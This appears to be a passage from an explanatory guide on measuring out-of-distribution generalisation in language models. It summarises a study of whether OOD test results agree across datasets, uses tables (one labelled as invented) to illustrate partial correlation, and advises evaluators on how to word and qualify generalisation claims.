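Even if effective robustness is measured correctly on tweets, the result might not hold for another kind of text. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that do unexpectedly well on one OOD test also do so on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on up to 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, a similar inference dataset, and tested them on seven other datasets at several points during fine-tuning.

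Scores on two OOD tests usually rise together as a model learns the task, so the researchers subtracted the score that the ID accuracy would predict at each point. They then calculated the correlation between what was left over on the two tests, which is called a partial correlation. An invented example with four checkpoints shows why this matters:

| Checkpoint | ID accuracy | Predicted OOD accuracy | Test A | Left over, A | Test B | Left over, B |
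|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 52% | +2 | 48% | −2 |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 56% | −2 | 60% | +2 |
| 3 | 80% | 66% | 64% | −2 | 68% | +2 |
| 4 | 90% | 74% | 76% | +2 | 72% | −2 |

The raw scores on A and B have a correlation of 0.90, but their partial correlation is −1, because every checkpoint that does better than expected on A does worse than expected on B.

Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the correlations between tests. Two tests could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models didn't show stronger agreement between tests, and neither training dataset clearly produced more. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so some of the correlations may be due to chance, and noise may explain part of the inconsistency.

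The ordinary scores already show how much the choice of test matters. These are averages over three runs with 128 training examples from SNLI, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | SciTail | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 30B | 96.1% | 86.0% | 76.8% | 49.7% |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0% | 84.1% | 60.7% | 69.6% |

An evaluator who used only SciTail, which is based on science questions, would conclude that OPT generalises better, while one who used only PAWS, which contains pairs of similarly worded sentences, would conclude the opposite.

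The study tested only fine-tuned models, and only on inference, so it doesn't show whether OOD tests agree for prompted models. A prompted model has no fine-tuning checkpoints, but an evaluator could do the same calculation with pretraining checkpoints or a range of prompts. The researchers also couldn't establish whether the models had seen the tests in pretraining. Their contamination checks were mostly inconclusive, and even OLMo2's open training data was harder to search than they had expected.

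### Three ways to word one result

The evaluator with 80% on product reviews and 72% on tweets could report the result in three ways.

The sentence "With a prompt chosen on product reviews, the model labelled 80% of 1,000 reviews and 72% of 1,000 tweets correctly" describes what the evaluator measured. It requires no assumption about the training data, and readers can judge it if they know the prompt, the checkpoint and the source of both datasets.

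An evaluator might report that a model scored 5 points higher on tweets than expected from its score on reviews, based on 30 other models. The evaluator then has to name those models, describe how they were trained and report how far their scores scatter around the fitted line. If they were fine-tuned on reviews and this model wasn't, the report should include that difference, because it could account for all 5 points.

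To claim that the model generalises to out-of-distribution (OOD) text, the evaluator would have to verify the shift by searching the data from every training stage and showing that text like these tweets, and tasks like this one, were absent or rare. They would also need evidence that "favourable" means the same thing in both datasets and that the tweets aren't simply easy. Even then, the result would support a claim only about tweets, and several different OOD tests would be needed to support a claim about unfamiliar text in general.

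If the evaluator can't verify the shift, the entry on the evaluation card stays "assumed", and the evaluator can state the assumption just as directly in the text. For example, the dataset description in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) has a sentence that begins "We assume that both benchmark datasets are out-of-distribution".
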